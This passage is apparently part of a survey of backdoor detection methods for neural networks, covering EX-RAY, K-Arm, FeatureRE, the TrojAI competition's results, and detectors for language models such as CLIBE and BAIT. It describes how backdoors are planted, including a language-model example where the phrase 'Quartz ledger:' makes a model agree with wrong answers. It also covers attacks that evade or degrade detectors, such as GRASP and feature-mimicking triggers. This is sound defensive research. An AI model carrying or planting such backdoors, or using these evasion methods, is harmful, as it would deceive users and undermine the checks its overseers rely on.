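An attacker could arrange such a coincidence. Liu and colleagues cut triggers out of a picture of a dog and planted them in CIFAR10 models with dog as the target class. EX-RAY caught all the backdoored models when the trigger had 80 or 120 pixels, 80 per cent at 160 pixels and half at 200. They argue that an attacker gains little by planting the 200-pixel trigger, because it already moves 70 per cent of images into the dog class in clean models. This is persuasive for 200 pixels, but the 160-pixel trigger works on 63 per cent of images in a clean model and already evades detection one time in five.

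Another attack used triggers that look to the model like a third class but produce internal features similar to the target's. EX-RAY detected all of the models attacked this way at 120 pixels, 75 per cent at 160 pixels and 65 per cent at 200.

They also trained a backdoored model so that images with the trigger would produce internal features like those of real images of the target class. EX-RAY still detected it at every setting where the attack worked, but false positives among 20 clean models rose from none to 65 per cent. The attack can't have changed the clean models, so the researchers presumably loosened the detector's settings to keep catching the backdoored one, though they don't say so. They consider the attack impractical because its strongest version lowers accuracy from 89 to 82 per cent, but a milder version that lowers accuracy only to 86 per cent still raises false positives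 to 35 per cent.

### Two-way reconstruction in K-Arm

K-Arm, which concentrates its search on the most promising pairs of classes, has its own test for natural triggers. Shen and colleagues reason that if two classes are similar, a small pattern can turn images of either into the other. A backdoor normally works in only one direction, so turning target images into the victim class should take a much larger pattern.

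K-Arm gives each victim v and target t a score A(v, t), which is higher if the current trigger is small and has been shrinking quickly. The symmetric version reconstructs a trigger in each direction and divides one score by the other:

$$A_{\text{sym}}(v,t)=\frac{A(v,t)}{A(t,v)}$$

The ratio is near 1 for a pair of similar classes and should be much higher for a real backdoor. Shen and colleagues apply this test only to label-specific backdoors, because classes rarely resemble one another closely enough for a natural trigger to work on all of them.

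Two CIFAR10 models from the repair experiment illustrate the idea. In the backdoored model, Liu and colleagues measured a trigger size of 21 in the direction of the backdoor and 48 in the opposite direction. In the clean model, the smallest trigger had a size of 24, and the trigger in the opposite direction had a size of 33. The smaller triggers are almost the same size in both models, but the difference between the two directions is larger in the backdoored model.

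The two teams tested their methods on the same TrojAI models, those with polygon triggers together with all the clean ones, so their accuracies are comparable:

| Round | K-Arm, one direction (%) | K-Arm, both directions (%) | ABS with EX-RAY (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 89 | 88 |
| 3 | 79 | 91 | 87 |
| 4 | 80 | 89 | 86 |

The two-way test improves K-Arm by 9 to 14 points, making it slightly better than ABS with EX-RAY. A defender can therefore remove most false alarms from natural patches without examining the model's internal features. The comparison with ABS doesn't show that comparing sizes is a better filter than comparing features, because K-Arm starts from better triggers. The second search raised K-Arm's time per model from between 111 and 166 seconds to between 204 and 341, still less than ABS and EX-RAY need together. But K-Arm's scope excludes large triggers and photo filters,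 for which a test that does not depend on size would be most useful.

### Reconstructing the trigger in feature space

EX-RAY uses internal features only after another scanner has reconstructed a trigger. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) uses them during the reconstruction. Its detector, FeatureRE, is meant for triggers such as warping, which change every image differently and have no fixed pattern of pixels to recover.

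They observed that such triggers can still have a constant effect inside the network. In backdoored CIFAR10 models, images with the trigger produced similar values on a small group of neurons, whatever else the images contained. If a is the list of internal features, m a mask that selects these neurons and t their typical values, the images with the trigger lie close to the set

$$H=\{a : m\cdot a=m\cdot t\}$$

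Fixing some coordinates while leaving the others free defines a flat surface, which the researchers call a hyperplane. FeatureRE searches for this surface and for an image transformation that leads to it.

The transformation G is itself a neural network, which can change each image in its own way. Let A be the part of the model up to its last convolutional layer and B the rest. For a target class y, FeatureRE solves

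$$\min_{G,m}\ \ell\big(B((1-m)\cdot A(x)+m\cdot t),\,y\big),\qquad t=\mathrm{mean}\big(m\cdot A(G(x))\big)$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss. The search inserts the typical features of transformed images into clean images and looks for values that move those images into the target class. To avoid a trivial answer, the transformed images must stay close to the originals, the selected features must vary little between images, and the mask must be small. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the recovered features move more than 80 per cent of images into the target class.

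FeatureRE and EX-RAY both copy selected features from one image to another. EX-RAY does this to test whether a known trigger uses the features that normally separate two classes. FeatureRE doesn't make this comparison and relies on its three limits to exclude natural features of the target class.

Wang, Mei and colleagues report an average accuracy of 93 per cent for FeatureRE over four datasets and seven attacks. On digit recognisers with warping triggers, FeatureRE detected nine of ten backdoored models, compared with seven for ABS and five for K-Arm. On traffic-sign models, it detected eight of ten, compared with five for ABS and four for K-Arm. It wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models in these two tests.

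## The TrojAI competition: how the approaches compared and why probes fell behind

Most of the scores so far come from researchers comparing their own detector with other people's. TrojAI is a useful check on those scores because its organisers ran the contestants' detectors themselves on hidden models. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the programme in 2019 and held contests from 2020 to 2024. IARPA's *TrojAI* page illustrates the attacks the programme is meant to prevent with a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but classifies anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

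Trigger reconstruction produced many of the best results. Litmus patterns, learned queries and universal perturbations rarely appear among them, although Cassandra led an early round.

### Hidden models and sealed programs

Each round covered one kind of model. The organisers trained a collection of clean and backdoored models and usually divided it into three sets. Contestants received the training set with its labels, and a hidden test set decided the public ranking. The third set, also hidden, served as a check on that ranking. A team can learn about the test set by resubmitting its detector and keeping whichever changes raise the score, but it gets no feedback from the third set.

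Contestants submitted programs, which the US standards institute, NIST, ran on machines with no network connection. Each team could submit a new program about every 12 hours. Reese and colleagues explain that if the teams had received the test models, people could have examined them by hand, and the contest would no longer have measured automated detection.

The organisers built 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. The first four numbered rounds used image classifiers that recognised artificial traffic signs, and each round included at least 1,000 models for training backdoor detectors. Later rounds covered language tasks, object detectors, game-playing agents and security software such as malware detectors. The training sets also shrank, to between 121 and 144 models for object detectors and as few as 48 for some security tasks, partly because the organisers wanted to encourage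 backdoor detectors that need little training.

The backdoors varied as well. Some triggers were coloured polygons placed on the sign or in the background, and others were filters that recoloured the whole image. Some worked on every class and some on a single victim class. Others worked only in a particular colour or in one part of the image, such as the bottom left of the sign. A single model could contain up to four backdoors. In object detectors, a trigger could make the model miss an object, report one that wasn't there, misplace it or mislabel it.

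### Scores by round

Reese and colleagues identify two main strategies, weight analysis and trigger inversion (their term for reconstruction), and don't treat probes as a separate category. They call inversion arguably the more successful strategy, especially as models grew larger. The table shows the best AUC they list for each strategy outside the language rounds, and the team that achieved it. Purdue University's team designed ABS, K-Arm and EX-RAY. SRI International, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) and Peraton Labs also held contracts under the programme.

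| Round | Models | Listed under inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, June 2020 | Traffic signs | 0.91 (Purdue) | none listed |
| 2, August 2020 | Traffic signs | 0.91 (Purdue) | none listed |
| 3, December 2020 | Traffic signs | 0.92 (Purdue) | none listed |
| 4, February 2021 | Traffic signs | 0.93 (SRI) | none listed |
| 10, August 2022 | Object detectors | 0.96 (Purdue) | 0.96 (Peraton) |
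| 11, September 2022 | Image classifiers | 0.86 (SRI) | 0.99 (Peraton) |
| 12, December 2022 | PDF malware detectors | none listed | 0.99 (ICSI) |
| 13, February 2023 | Object detectors | 0.93 (Purdue) | 0.75 (ICSI) |
| 14, July 2023 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 (SRI) | 1.00 (Peraton) |
| 16, August 2023 | Game-playing agents | 1.00 (SRI) | 0.95 (ICSI) |
| 17, November 2023 | Android malware detectors | 0.99 (SRI) | 0.99 (ICSI) |
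| 18, February 2024 | Botnet traffic detectors | 0.71 (SRI) | 0.72 (ICSI) |

Seven of these rounds have scores for both strategies. Inversion is well ahead in round 13 and slightly ahead in round 16, weight analysis is well ahead in round 11, and the other four are practically tied. Outside the language rounds, the case for inversion therefore depends on round 13 and the early traffic-sign rounds, which have no weight-analysis scores for comparison.

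Round 13 also fits the claim about model size. Its object detectors average about 0.3 gigabytes each, twice the size of those in round 10, where the two strategies tied. ICSI found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. This could be because a larger network has more room to spread a backdoor thinly over many weights, or because the detector has to learn from more features with the same number of examples.

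### What the inversion column contains

SRI's detector for game-playing agents reconstructs nothing. It takes observations from ordinary play, in which the agent has to avoid lava, and measures how sensitive the agent's decisions are to each part of what it observes. If s is an observation and z_a(s) is the agent's score for action a, the detector computes

$$J_{a,i}(s)=\frac{\partial z_a(s)}{\partial s_i}$$

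for every action a and every element i of the observation. It does the same for the agent's estimate of how well the game is going. A neural network trained on agents labelled clean or backdoored then uses these derivatives to classify a new agent. In SRI's example, the sight of lava counted against moving towards it in a clean agent, but not in a backdoored one.

Reese and colleagues discuss this method in their chapter on inversion, though they acknowledge that it does not explicitly perform inversion. It works much like a trained probe. The defender runs the suspect model on ordinary inputs and passes its responses to a classifier trained on labelled models. The main difference from litmus patterns is that the classifier receives derivatives instead of raw outputs, so the defender needs access to the model's internals. The method scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on the two game rounds and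 needed no adjustment for the new environments in the second. The chapter doesn't explain how SRI's detectors for the two malware rounds worked.

The chapter on weight analysis has a similar problem. One of its methods runs the model on images containing candidate triggers and computes how the loss changes with each weight. With this method, SRI's AUC was 0.90 in round 11 and 0.91 in round 12, compared with 0.68 and 0.67 using summaries of the weights alone. In round 13, this method did no better than chance, perhaps because the candidate triggers didn't activate the backdoors.

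Probes fell behind on image models but not in every domain. In round 16, SRI's method had an AUC of 1.00 and the best weight-analysis method had 0.95. The chapters on detection describe no true reconstruction method for game-playing agents.

### Linear weight classification

Huster and colleagues, the Peraton team in the table, built a strong detector that needs neither a trigger nor a probe. They treat each model's weights as one long list of numbers and train a logistic regression to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

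A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, so they keep only the most informative ones. They start by choosing the 25 groups of weights that best separate the labelled models, which prevents one very large layer from crowding out a small but informative one. Within those groups, they rank the labelled models by each individual weight k, calculate the AUC of that ranking, and keep the 1,000 weights with the highest values of

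$$\sigma_k=\lvert \mathrm{AUC}_k-0.5\rvert$$

A weight that is always higher in backdoored models has an AUC of 1, and one that is always lower has an AUC of 0. The two are equally useful, and σ has its maximum value of 0.5 for both.

Two more steps make the lists comparable. If all the models started from the same public network, Huster and colleagues subtract that network's weights, leaving only what later training changed. If the models started from random weights, the same feature can end up in a different neuron in each network, so they sort the weights in each group by size. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.00 on the 2022 challenge's ten-class photograph classifiers. On one architecture in round 11, whose models shared a starting network, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 because it discarded useful information about the weights' positions.

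The same method, without being tailored to each task, matched or beat the best competing entry in rounds 10, 11 and 14. In round 13 it had an AUC of 0.52, compared with 0.93 for Purdue's reconstruction method, the only entry above 0.8. The test models in that round came from different data and had different triggers from the training models.

It isn't clear what the classifier detects. Huster and colleagues found that the average size of the weights didn't distinguish clean from backdoored models in round 11, although backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. The two groups overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than chance. A classifier given the size of each layer's weights separately was 64 per cent accurate, so the groups do differ, but nobody has explained why.

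### Litmus patterns and reconstruction on the same models

No TrojAI round provides scores for both litmus patterns and reconstruction, but Hossain and Oates (2024) tested both on the same models in *Advancing Security in AI Systems*. They had not designed any of the earlier detectors, and they used the original researchers' code for TABOR and the TrojanNet Detector. However, they had IARPA funding, Oates belonged to a TrojAI team, and they intended the comparison to show the strengths of their own new method.

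One set had 450 digit recognisers, 50 of them for testing. Every backdoor in it used the same trigger, a white square in the bottom right corner that made the model classify a 0 as a 9. The other set was the round 1 traffic-sign models, with 1,000 for training and 100 for testing.

| Detector | Digits: AUC | Digits: accuracy (%) | Traffic signs: AUC | Traffic signs: accuracy (%) | Traffic signs: time (s) |
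|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litmus patterns | 0.85 | 84 | 0.79 | 78 | 8,751 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.78 | 77 | 0.76 | 76 | 5,234 |
| ABS | 0.82 | 81 | 0.77 | 77 | 6,209 |
| TABOR | 0.76 | 74 | 0.75 | 75 | 13,289 |
| TrojanNet Detector | 0.79 | 79 | 0.78 | 77 | 12,789 |
| K-Arm | 0.91 | 91 | 0.87 | 86 | 1,342 |
| Hossain and Oates's own | 0.98 | 97 | 0.96 | 96 | 809 |

Litmus patterns do better than every reconstruction method except K-Arm, but the differences are small. On the traffic signs, litmus patterns lead Neural Cleanse by two models out of 100 and trail K-Arm by eight. The error margins, about ten percentage points, overlap in both cases. By cross-entropy, litmus patterns do worse than Neural Cleanse on the traffic signs, at 0.51 against 0.45.

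The digit result is lower than one would expect, because every training and test model had the same trigger in the same place, which should be easy for a method that learns from examples. Kolouri and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.99 for five patterns on digits, with triggers not used to train the patterns. Litmus patterns, like most other detectors, seem to do worse when other researchers test them.

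The probes also lost their advantage in speed. Scanning 100 models with trained patterns takes seconds, so most of the 8,751 seconds must have gone to training the patterns, which took 500 passes through the labelled models. That total excludes the time it took to create those models.

The detector that beat all the others analyses weights. Hossain and Oates compress each layer of each model to 2,000 numbers, look for components that many models share, and train a classifier on the results. The detector's AUC on the round 1 test models was 0.96, higher than Purdue's 0.91 in the contest, but the models were already public when Hossain and Oates did this work.

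### Overfitting to the reference models

A trained probe depends on its reference models, and an attacker's model may not resemble them. Reese and colleagues distinguish overfitting, where a detector memorises the particular models it has seen, from over-specialisation, where it works only on models of the same kind.

There is good evidence that detectors trained on labelled models over-specialise. Linear weight classification failed in round 13. When Hossain and Oates trained their classifier on the digit models and tested it on the traffic-sign models, its AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.66. Litmus patterns had earlier performed worse when the trigger changed by only two pixels a side. But over-specialisation isn't inevitable. When Huster and colleagues trained on clothing classifiers with one type of trigger and tested on those with another, the AUC stayed between 0.83 and 1.00.

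Reconstruction has both problems too. The organisers reran the detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on models from the other two rounds. SRI's round 4 detectors did well on that round but poorly on the earlier two. Purdue's did well on rounds 2 and 4 and reasonably on round 3. Both teams had developed reconstruction methods, but SRI's published method from this period feeds properties of the reconstructed triggers, such as their shape and colour, to a trained classifier. That may be why SRI's detectors transferred less well, although Reese and colleagues don't say which method each submission used.

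Purdue overfitted as well. Three of its early round 4 submissions did very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones. The next did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the programme's target. A team using reconstruction still has to choose search settings and thresholds, and it can fit these too closely to the training models.

Overfitting is a real weakness of trained probes, but it accounts for only part of the gap. MNTD's poor result in the 2022 challenge is the most direct loss for a trained probe, and over-specialisation can't explain it, because MNTD's training and test models came from the same process. MNTD may have memorised its few labelled models, but the Exness team had the same ones and got a near-perfect score, largely by weight analysis.

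### The cost of reference models

Litmus patterns and MNTD need a new collection of models for every task and every list of classes. Reese and colleagues report that training one TrojAI image classifier took five to ten hours on an A100, a powerful graphics card. At that rate, training 1,000 reference models on a single card would take about seven to fourteen months. K-Arm needs roughly five minutes to scan a model, so a defender could run at least 60,000 scans in the same time.

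The need for labelled models is a strong reason for a company with a few downloaded models to prefer reconstruction, but it does little to explain the contest results, because the organisers trained the models and gave them to contestants. Each early image round provided about 1,000, as many as Kolouri and colleagues used. Weight analysis also needs these labelled models, and it equalled or beat the listed inversion scores in rounds 10 and 11.

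The later, smaller training sets may have mattered more. Linear weight classification needs about 50 labelled models per architecture to work well. In a language round with about 23 models for each combination of task and architecture, many of its classifiers did poorly. MNTD reportedly worked well with 256 models, more than the object-detection rounds supplied in total. But nobody appears to have measured how a probe's score changes with the size of a TrojAI training set, so this is a conjecture.

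Reconstruction has a different drawback, which is that researchers must adapt it to each new kind of model. It kept its lead in round 13 only because they had adapted it to object detectors. An object detector evaluates thousands of overlapping boxes in an image, and a trigger could affect any of them. In round 10, backdoor scanners had ten minutes per model, but existing ones such as Neural Cleanse and ABS would have taken about 50 hours. Purdue's team designed a new search called ODSCAN, which takes a few hundred seconds. It starts with all the boxes, soon narrows to those that the model assigns to the target class with unusually high confidence, and looks only for polygon-shaped triggers. In its designers' tests on 594 models, ODSCAN was 94 per cent accurate, compared with an average of 61 per cent for six adapted image scanners.

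### Similar classes

A clean model with similar classes can be as easy to fool as a backdoored one, which can cause false alarms. TrojAI's evaluators found that these persisted throughout the programme despite their precautions.

Reconstruction has the same problem, as ABS's false alarms in round 2 showed before EX-RAY filtered them. The problem also occurs in object detectors, where ODSCAN found that patches optimised on clean models could succeed more than half the time. Some planted triggers worked only if their pattern was almost exact, and for these models the reconstructed trigger succeeded just 50 to 70 per cent of the time. These ranges overlap, so the success rate alone can't separate clean from backdoored models. ODSCAN also compares how confidently the model classifies each affected box.

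Reconstruction has an advantage because it produces a pattern that the defender can test further, for example by checking which internal features it changes, as EX-RAY does, or whether it works in both directions, as K-Arm does. A universal perturbation allows fewer such tests because it combines whatever weaknesses the model has, and a list of logits allows fewer still. This argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it by running a probe on the same models with and without similar classes.

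Adversarial training had made natural triggers rarer in round 3. If similar classes were the main obstacle for probes, a perturbation-based detector should therefore have been more accurate in that round than in round 1. Instead, the detector by Edraki and colleagues became much less accurate, while Purdue's AUC hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the two rounds differed in other ways and Edraki and colleagues had fewer clean images for round 3.

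Some false alarms are partly correct. Reese and colleagues describe natural backdoors that models acquire by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and note that an attacker could exploit them in the same way as planted ones. A user who wants a safe model may be glad of the warning, but it counts as an error in the contest.

### Large triggers

Perturbation fingerprints rely on a backdoor bringing clean images closer to a decision boundary. A trigger that alters most of the image doesn't have to do this, because the altered image can be far from the original. An ordinary small perturbation would then reveal little.

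The evidence suggests that large triggers are a greater problem for reconstruction than for other methods. Neural Cleanse missed every trigger covering more than 6 per cent of the image in Liu and colleagues' tests. Reese and colleagues list the assumption that a trigger is small, at least in its effect on internal features, among the main limitations of inversion. They also note that colour filters challenge methods that look for a compact patch. MNTD did slightly better on whole-image patterns than on patches in small photographs. When Fares and Nandakumar retested Cassandra, it did somewhat worse on blended images than on patches, but it beat Neural Cleanse on both.

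Large triggers should therefore narrow the gap instead of causing it. They could still explain why a particular perturbation-based detector missed the filter backdoors in TrojAI. Settling this would require separate polygon and filter scores from such a detector, like those Liu and colleagues reported for EX-RAY.

### Triggers that depend on the victim class

The way the organisers trained label-specific backdoors suggests another explanation. They often also put the trigger on images from other classes and kept the correct labels, so the network had to learn that the trigger matters only on images of the victim class.

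Kolouri and colleagues did not train their models to ignore the trigger on images outside the victim class, which may be why litmus patterns work without showing any victim-class object. The same pattern might have no effect on a TrojAI model that was trained to do so. Reconstruction avoids this problem because it adds the trigger to real images of the victim class.

Several earlier results fit this account:

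- Cassandra did well on the first collections, where the trigger worked on every class.
- In Hossain and Oates's comparison, which used universal backdoors for the traffic signs, litmus patterns were about as accurate as Neural Cleanse.
- In Fu and colleagues' tests, which used the stricter training, the TrojanNet Detector starting from noise caught far fewer label-specific backdoors than universal ones in ResNet-50 models.
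- FreeEagle, which generates internal features for each class and so supplies the victim class itself, still caught most of those label-specific backdoors.

The evidence is indirect, because these tests differ in many other respects. A simple direct test would be to train two sets of networks with label-specific backdoors, include correctly labelled images with the trigger in the training data for only one set, and run litmus patterns on both.

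The organisers of the 2022 challenge trained networks to ignore patterns similar to the trigger, which may have hurt MNTD in a related way. Very exact triggers also make reconstruction harder, as they did for ODSCAN. Researchers at Indiana University designed an attack, GRASP, that alters how quickly a model's output changes around triggered inputs. They report that it defeats gradient-based reconstruction while the backdoor still works.

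### Who entered the contest

The rankings also depend on which methods the teams chose to develop. TrojAI had four main contractors, and the chapters on detection describe no entry based on litmus patterns or MNTD. But Purdue's team worked on reconstruction throughout the programme and produced a new system whenever the contest changed. K-Arm and ODSCAN build on years of such improvements since Neural Cleanse. Hossain and Oates's results suggest that litmus patterns can compete with the original Neural Cleanse but probably not with K-Arm.

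The teams may have ignored litmus patterns because the patterns worked badly in early trials, or because reconstruction already looked more promising. The published results don't show which, so the absence of litmus patterns from the top of the rankings is weaker evidence against them than a low score would be.

### A score without a trigger

Unlike reconstruction, most probes return only a number, with no trigger for the user to test. Reese and colleagues list this lack of evidence as a drawback of weight analysis, and litmus patterns and MNTD have the same drawback.

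The lack of a reconstructed trigger can't have lowered a probe's score directly, since the leaderboard recorded only each detector's probability that a model was backdoored. It may have lowered the score indirectly, because a team with a trigger can examine it and discard false alarms. EX-RAY raised the AUC of ABS in all three rounds where Liu and colleagues submitted it. A similar filter for litmus patterns could examine only the logits.

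A trigger is also useful for repair. Late in the programme, the organisers concluded that discarding every suspect model was often impractical and began to score attempts to remove backdoors. Their measure, fidelity, rewards a detector's user for disabling the backdoor without damaging the model:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{S_{\text{before}}-S_{\text{after}}}{S_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

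S is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack succeeds, and A is the accuracy on clean inputs. If a repair cuts the attack's success from 90 to 9 per cent and lowers accuracy from 80 to 72 per cent, the fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

A defender who has reconstructed the trigger can retrain the model on triggered images with their correct labels, or identify the neurons that respond to the trigger and switch them off. The FeatureRE paper reports using reconstructed features to reduce attack success to 0.26 per cent while preserving accuracy on clean images. A detection score alone doesn't give the defender a trigger to work from, although some repair methods, such as retraining on clean data, don't need one.

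Reconstructing a trigger doesn't guarantee a successful repair, because the reconstructed pattern may differ from the attacker's and a model can contain several backdoors. Reese and colleagues consider completely removing backdoors an unsolved problem. They suggest using weight analysis to screen large numbers of models quickly, then running reconstruction on the suspicious ones to obtain evidence. A trained probe could also do the screening where suitable reference models already exist.

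## Backdoor detection in language models

Trained probes need suitable reference models, which rarely exist for large language models. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a backdoor in one works much as it does in an image classifier. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model is trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker adds the phrase "Quartz ledger:" to the start of some training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. After training, the model corrects a user who suggests Quito, but agrees if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:". It still answers about 88 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, as it would without the backdoor.

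A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² five-token phrases, any of which could be the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem because there are so many possible phrases and because a trigger can also be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

### Which steps of an image probe survive

With litmus patterns or MNTD, the defender trains reference models, optimises inputs on them, runs those inputs through the suspect model, collects the outputs in a fixed-length list and passes the list to a classifier. Only the step of running inputs through the suspect model applies unchanged to language models.

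Reference models are the most obvious obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, so 1,000 of them would take up 14 terabytes. TrojAI's evaluators trained 209 language models for their April 2024 round, but the round contained only 12. A defender could save most of the storage by training small sets of add-on weights for one shared model, but would still have to guess what the attacker wants the model to do, and a language model can misbehave in far more ways than a classifier.

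Optimising the inputs is difficult because tokens are discrete and can't be changed in small steps the way pixel values can. MNTD tunes word vectors instead, but Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *CLIBE* that its tests on text covered only small one-layer networks of an older type.

Trigger reconstruction faces the same difficulty, but Purdue's team worked around it for text classifiers. Their search treats each word of the trigger as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, then gradually forces the mixture towards a single word. On 1,584 models from TrojAI rounds 6 to 8, it was consistently more accurate than four earlier methods. The best entries in rounds 5 to 9, which covered tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, met the programme's goal with cross-entropies between 0.25 and 0.31.

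These models had a few known labels that the defender could try as targets. When a model writes free text, the defender knows neither the trigger nor the output that the trigger is meant to produce. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that the search objective then oscillates so severely that the optimiser often recovers neither.

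Collecting the outputs is also harder. A traffic-sign classifier returns 43 logits per image, while a language model returns one for every token in its vocabulary, for each token it writes. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, ten prompts would give the backdoor detector 320,000 logits from the first output token alone, and lists from different model families wouldn't match because their vocabularies differ. Language models also lack the short list of target classes in which Neural Cleanse and MM-BD look for an outlier.

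Perturbation fingerprints and feature comparison work a little better, but only on text classifiers, because both need a label that the perturbation or trigger changes. In a chatbot, an ordinary instruction such as "Translate into French" at the start of a prompt changes the whole answer, as the user intends. Ordinary words can also act like triggers in text classifiers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes any review towards a positive classification, and argues that a detector must exclude such words from its search.

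A fixed set of prompts may also miss a backdoor because none of the prompts contains the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines backdoored versions of BERT, an early language model often used for classification. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. In these models, it concentrated on the trigger when the trigger was present but looked normal on clean text. A litmus pattern may resemble many triggers at once, but a 1,000-token prompt can contain at most 999 of the about one billion possible two-token phrases.

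### CLIBE: changing the weights instead of the input

Text is discrete, but a language model's weights are continuous. Zeng and colleagues use this in CLIBE, which does not reconstruct a trigger and is the method most similar to the perturbation methods for images. The defender looks for a change to the suspect model's weights that makes it misclassify a few texts, then checks whether the same change affects other texts.

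They designed it for dynamic backdoors, whose trigger is a property of the text such as its style or grammar. In one attack, the trigger is a sentence structure, so "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." The triggered sentences share no particular word, so trigger reconstruction has no fixed phrase to find. Existing reconstruction methods did find words that worked on some sets of clean sentences, but Zeng and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen set has less than a 5 per cent chance of yielding words that succeed 80 per cent of the time.

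For each pair of victim label and target label, the defender collects texts that the model confidently assigns to the victim label. She takes a small group S of them and searches for a change δ to the weights θ of the attention layers that moves this group to the target label t. In outline, she solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{x\in S}\ell\big(t,\,f_{\theta+\delta}(x)\big)$$

CLIBE then runs the altered model on the remaining texts and measures the entropy of the resulting differences between logits. The entropy is low if the alteration affects all the texts by similar amounts, and CLIBE reports a backdoor if the entropy is below a threshold.

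The reasoning is that a dynamic trigger needs many neurons to recognise it, and these stay inactive on ordinary text. A suitable change to the weights can activate them without the trigger. They then dominate the model's decision whatever the text contains, so a change fitted to a few texts also works on the others. A clean model has no such neurons, so the change should generalise less evenly.

Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on three dynamic attacks, two types of transformer and four classification tasks. Its average AUC was above 0.95. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of backdoors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was above 0.90. They also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face, a public repository, and found one that probably had a dynamic backdoor. A single alarm among 49 models suggests false alarms are uncommon, although nobody knows which of the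 other 48 are clean.

CLIBE needs full access to the model's weights, a list of labels, and texts on roughly the right subject. Sentences written by ChatGPT also worked as the texts. Zeng and colleagues extended CLIBE to a text generator with 1.3 billion parameters by looking for backdoors that make it write toxic text. A defender who does the same apparently has to decide in advance which kind of misbehaviour to look for.

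### BAIT and the TrojAI rounds

BAIT, by Purdue's TrojAI team, reconstructs the attacker's chosen output but not the trigger. When an attacker trains a model to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence, the model learns that each token of the sentence follows the one before. Reese and colleagues describe a proof that, under certain assumptions, if the sentence's first token comes after a harmless prompt without the trigger, the model still gives the rest a high probability on average.

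One of the team's test sentences was "Michael! He is the best!" If the defender makes a model with this backdoor start its answers to many unrelated prompts with "Michael", the model should tend to complete the sentence the same way each time. A clean model's continuation should depend on the prompt.

The defender doesn't know the first token, so she tries every token in the vocabulary. For each starting token y₁ and a set of n harmless prompts x₁ to x_n, the basic method extends the sentence with the token that has the highest average probability:

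$$y_{t+1}=\arg\max_{y}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p\big(y\mid x_i,\,y_1,\dots,y_t\big)$$

If the averages stay high from token to token, the tokens probably form the attacker's sentence. The averages are imprecise when there are few prompts, so BAIT follows several of the best candidates at each step and uses entropy to discard unpromising ones. It reports a backdoor if the final score exceeds 0.9.

Like an image probe, BAIT runs shared, harmless inputs through the model and judges the model by its outputs. It searches over first tokens instead of using optimised inputs and reference models. BAIT requires only the model's output probabilities, and its developers also tested it on three closed OpenAI models that they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

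In tests on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. The team also adapted five other methods to search for a trigger and its output at the same time, and these averaged 0.61. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the same two AUCs but counts 153 models and six types of attack, presumably because the published version includes further experiments.

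Trigger reconstruction usually did better in contests on images. Here the reconstruction methods almost never produced a trigger that made the model write the recovered sentence exactly, and the team had to count approximate matches to give them any score. However, BAIT's own designers adapted these methods, some of which were originally meant for other purposes, so a search designed for backdoors in language models might do better.

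BAIT also ranked first in TrojAI's April 2024 round, with an AUC of 1.00 on both versions of the test. It achieved this score on the second version at the first attempt and without any adjustment. If six of the round's 12 models had backdoors, a random ranking would have only a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But a detector that makes occasional mistakes could easily make none on 12 models. The round also suited BAIT very well, because every trigger and target was a fixed sequence of tokens, and the organisers included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

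Detectors did much worse in the October 2024 round, which used models trained to follow instructions. Every detector submitted had an AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0, which is worse than the cross-entropy from always answering 0.5. Reese and colleagues do not explain the failure. In a separate study, they describe two backdoored models that become condescending when a trigger word appears. If the October models had backdoors of that kind, BAIT would have had no fixed sentence to find.

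BAIT's main limitation is its dependence on a fixed output. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs* studies models that write insecure code, which can take many forms. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed a backdoor that did not fit its assumptions, though it raised no false alarms on the clean models.

Clean models could cause false alarms for a different reason. They memorize many phrases, so a model that begins an answer with "Lorem" may well continue with "ipsum dolor sit amet" whatever the prompt. Such a phrase would be the output-side counterpart of a natural trigger. The high AUC suggests that these phrases seldom scored as high as planted sentences in the team's tests.

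### Microsoft's scanner: triggers from memory

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that does recover the trigger. It gets candidate triggers from the suspect model instead of searching all possible phrases. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

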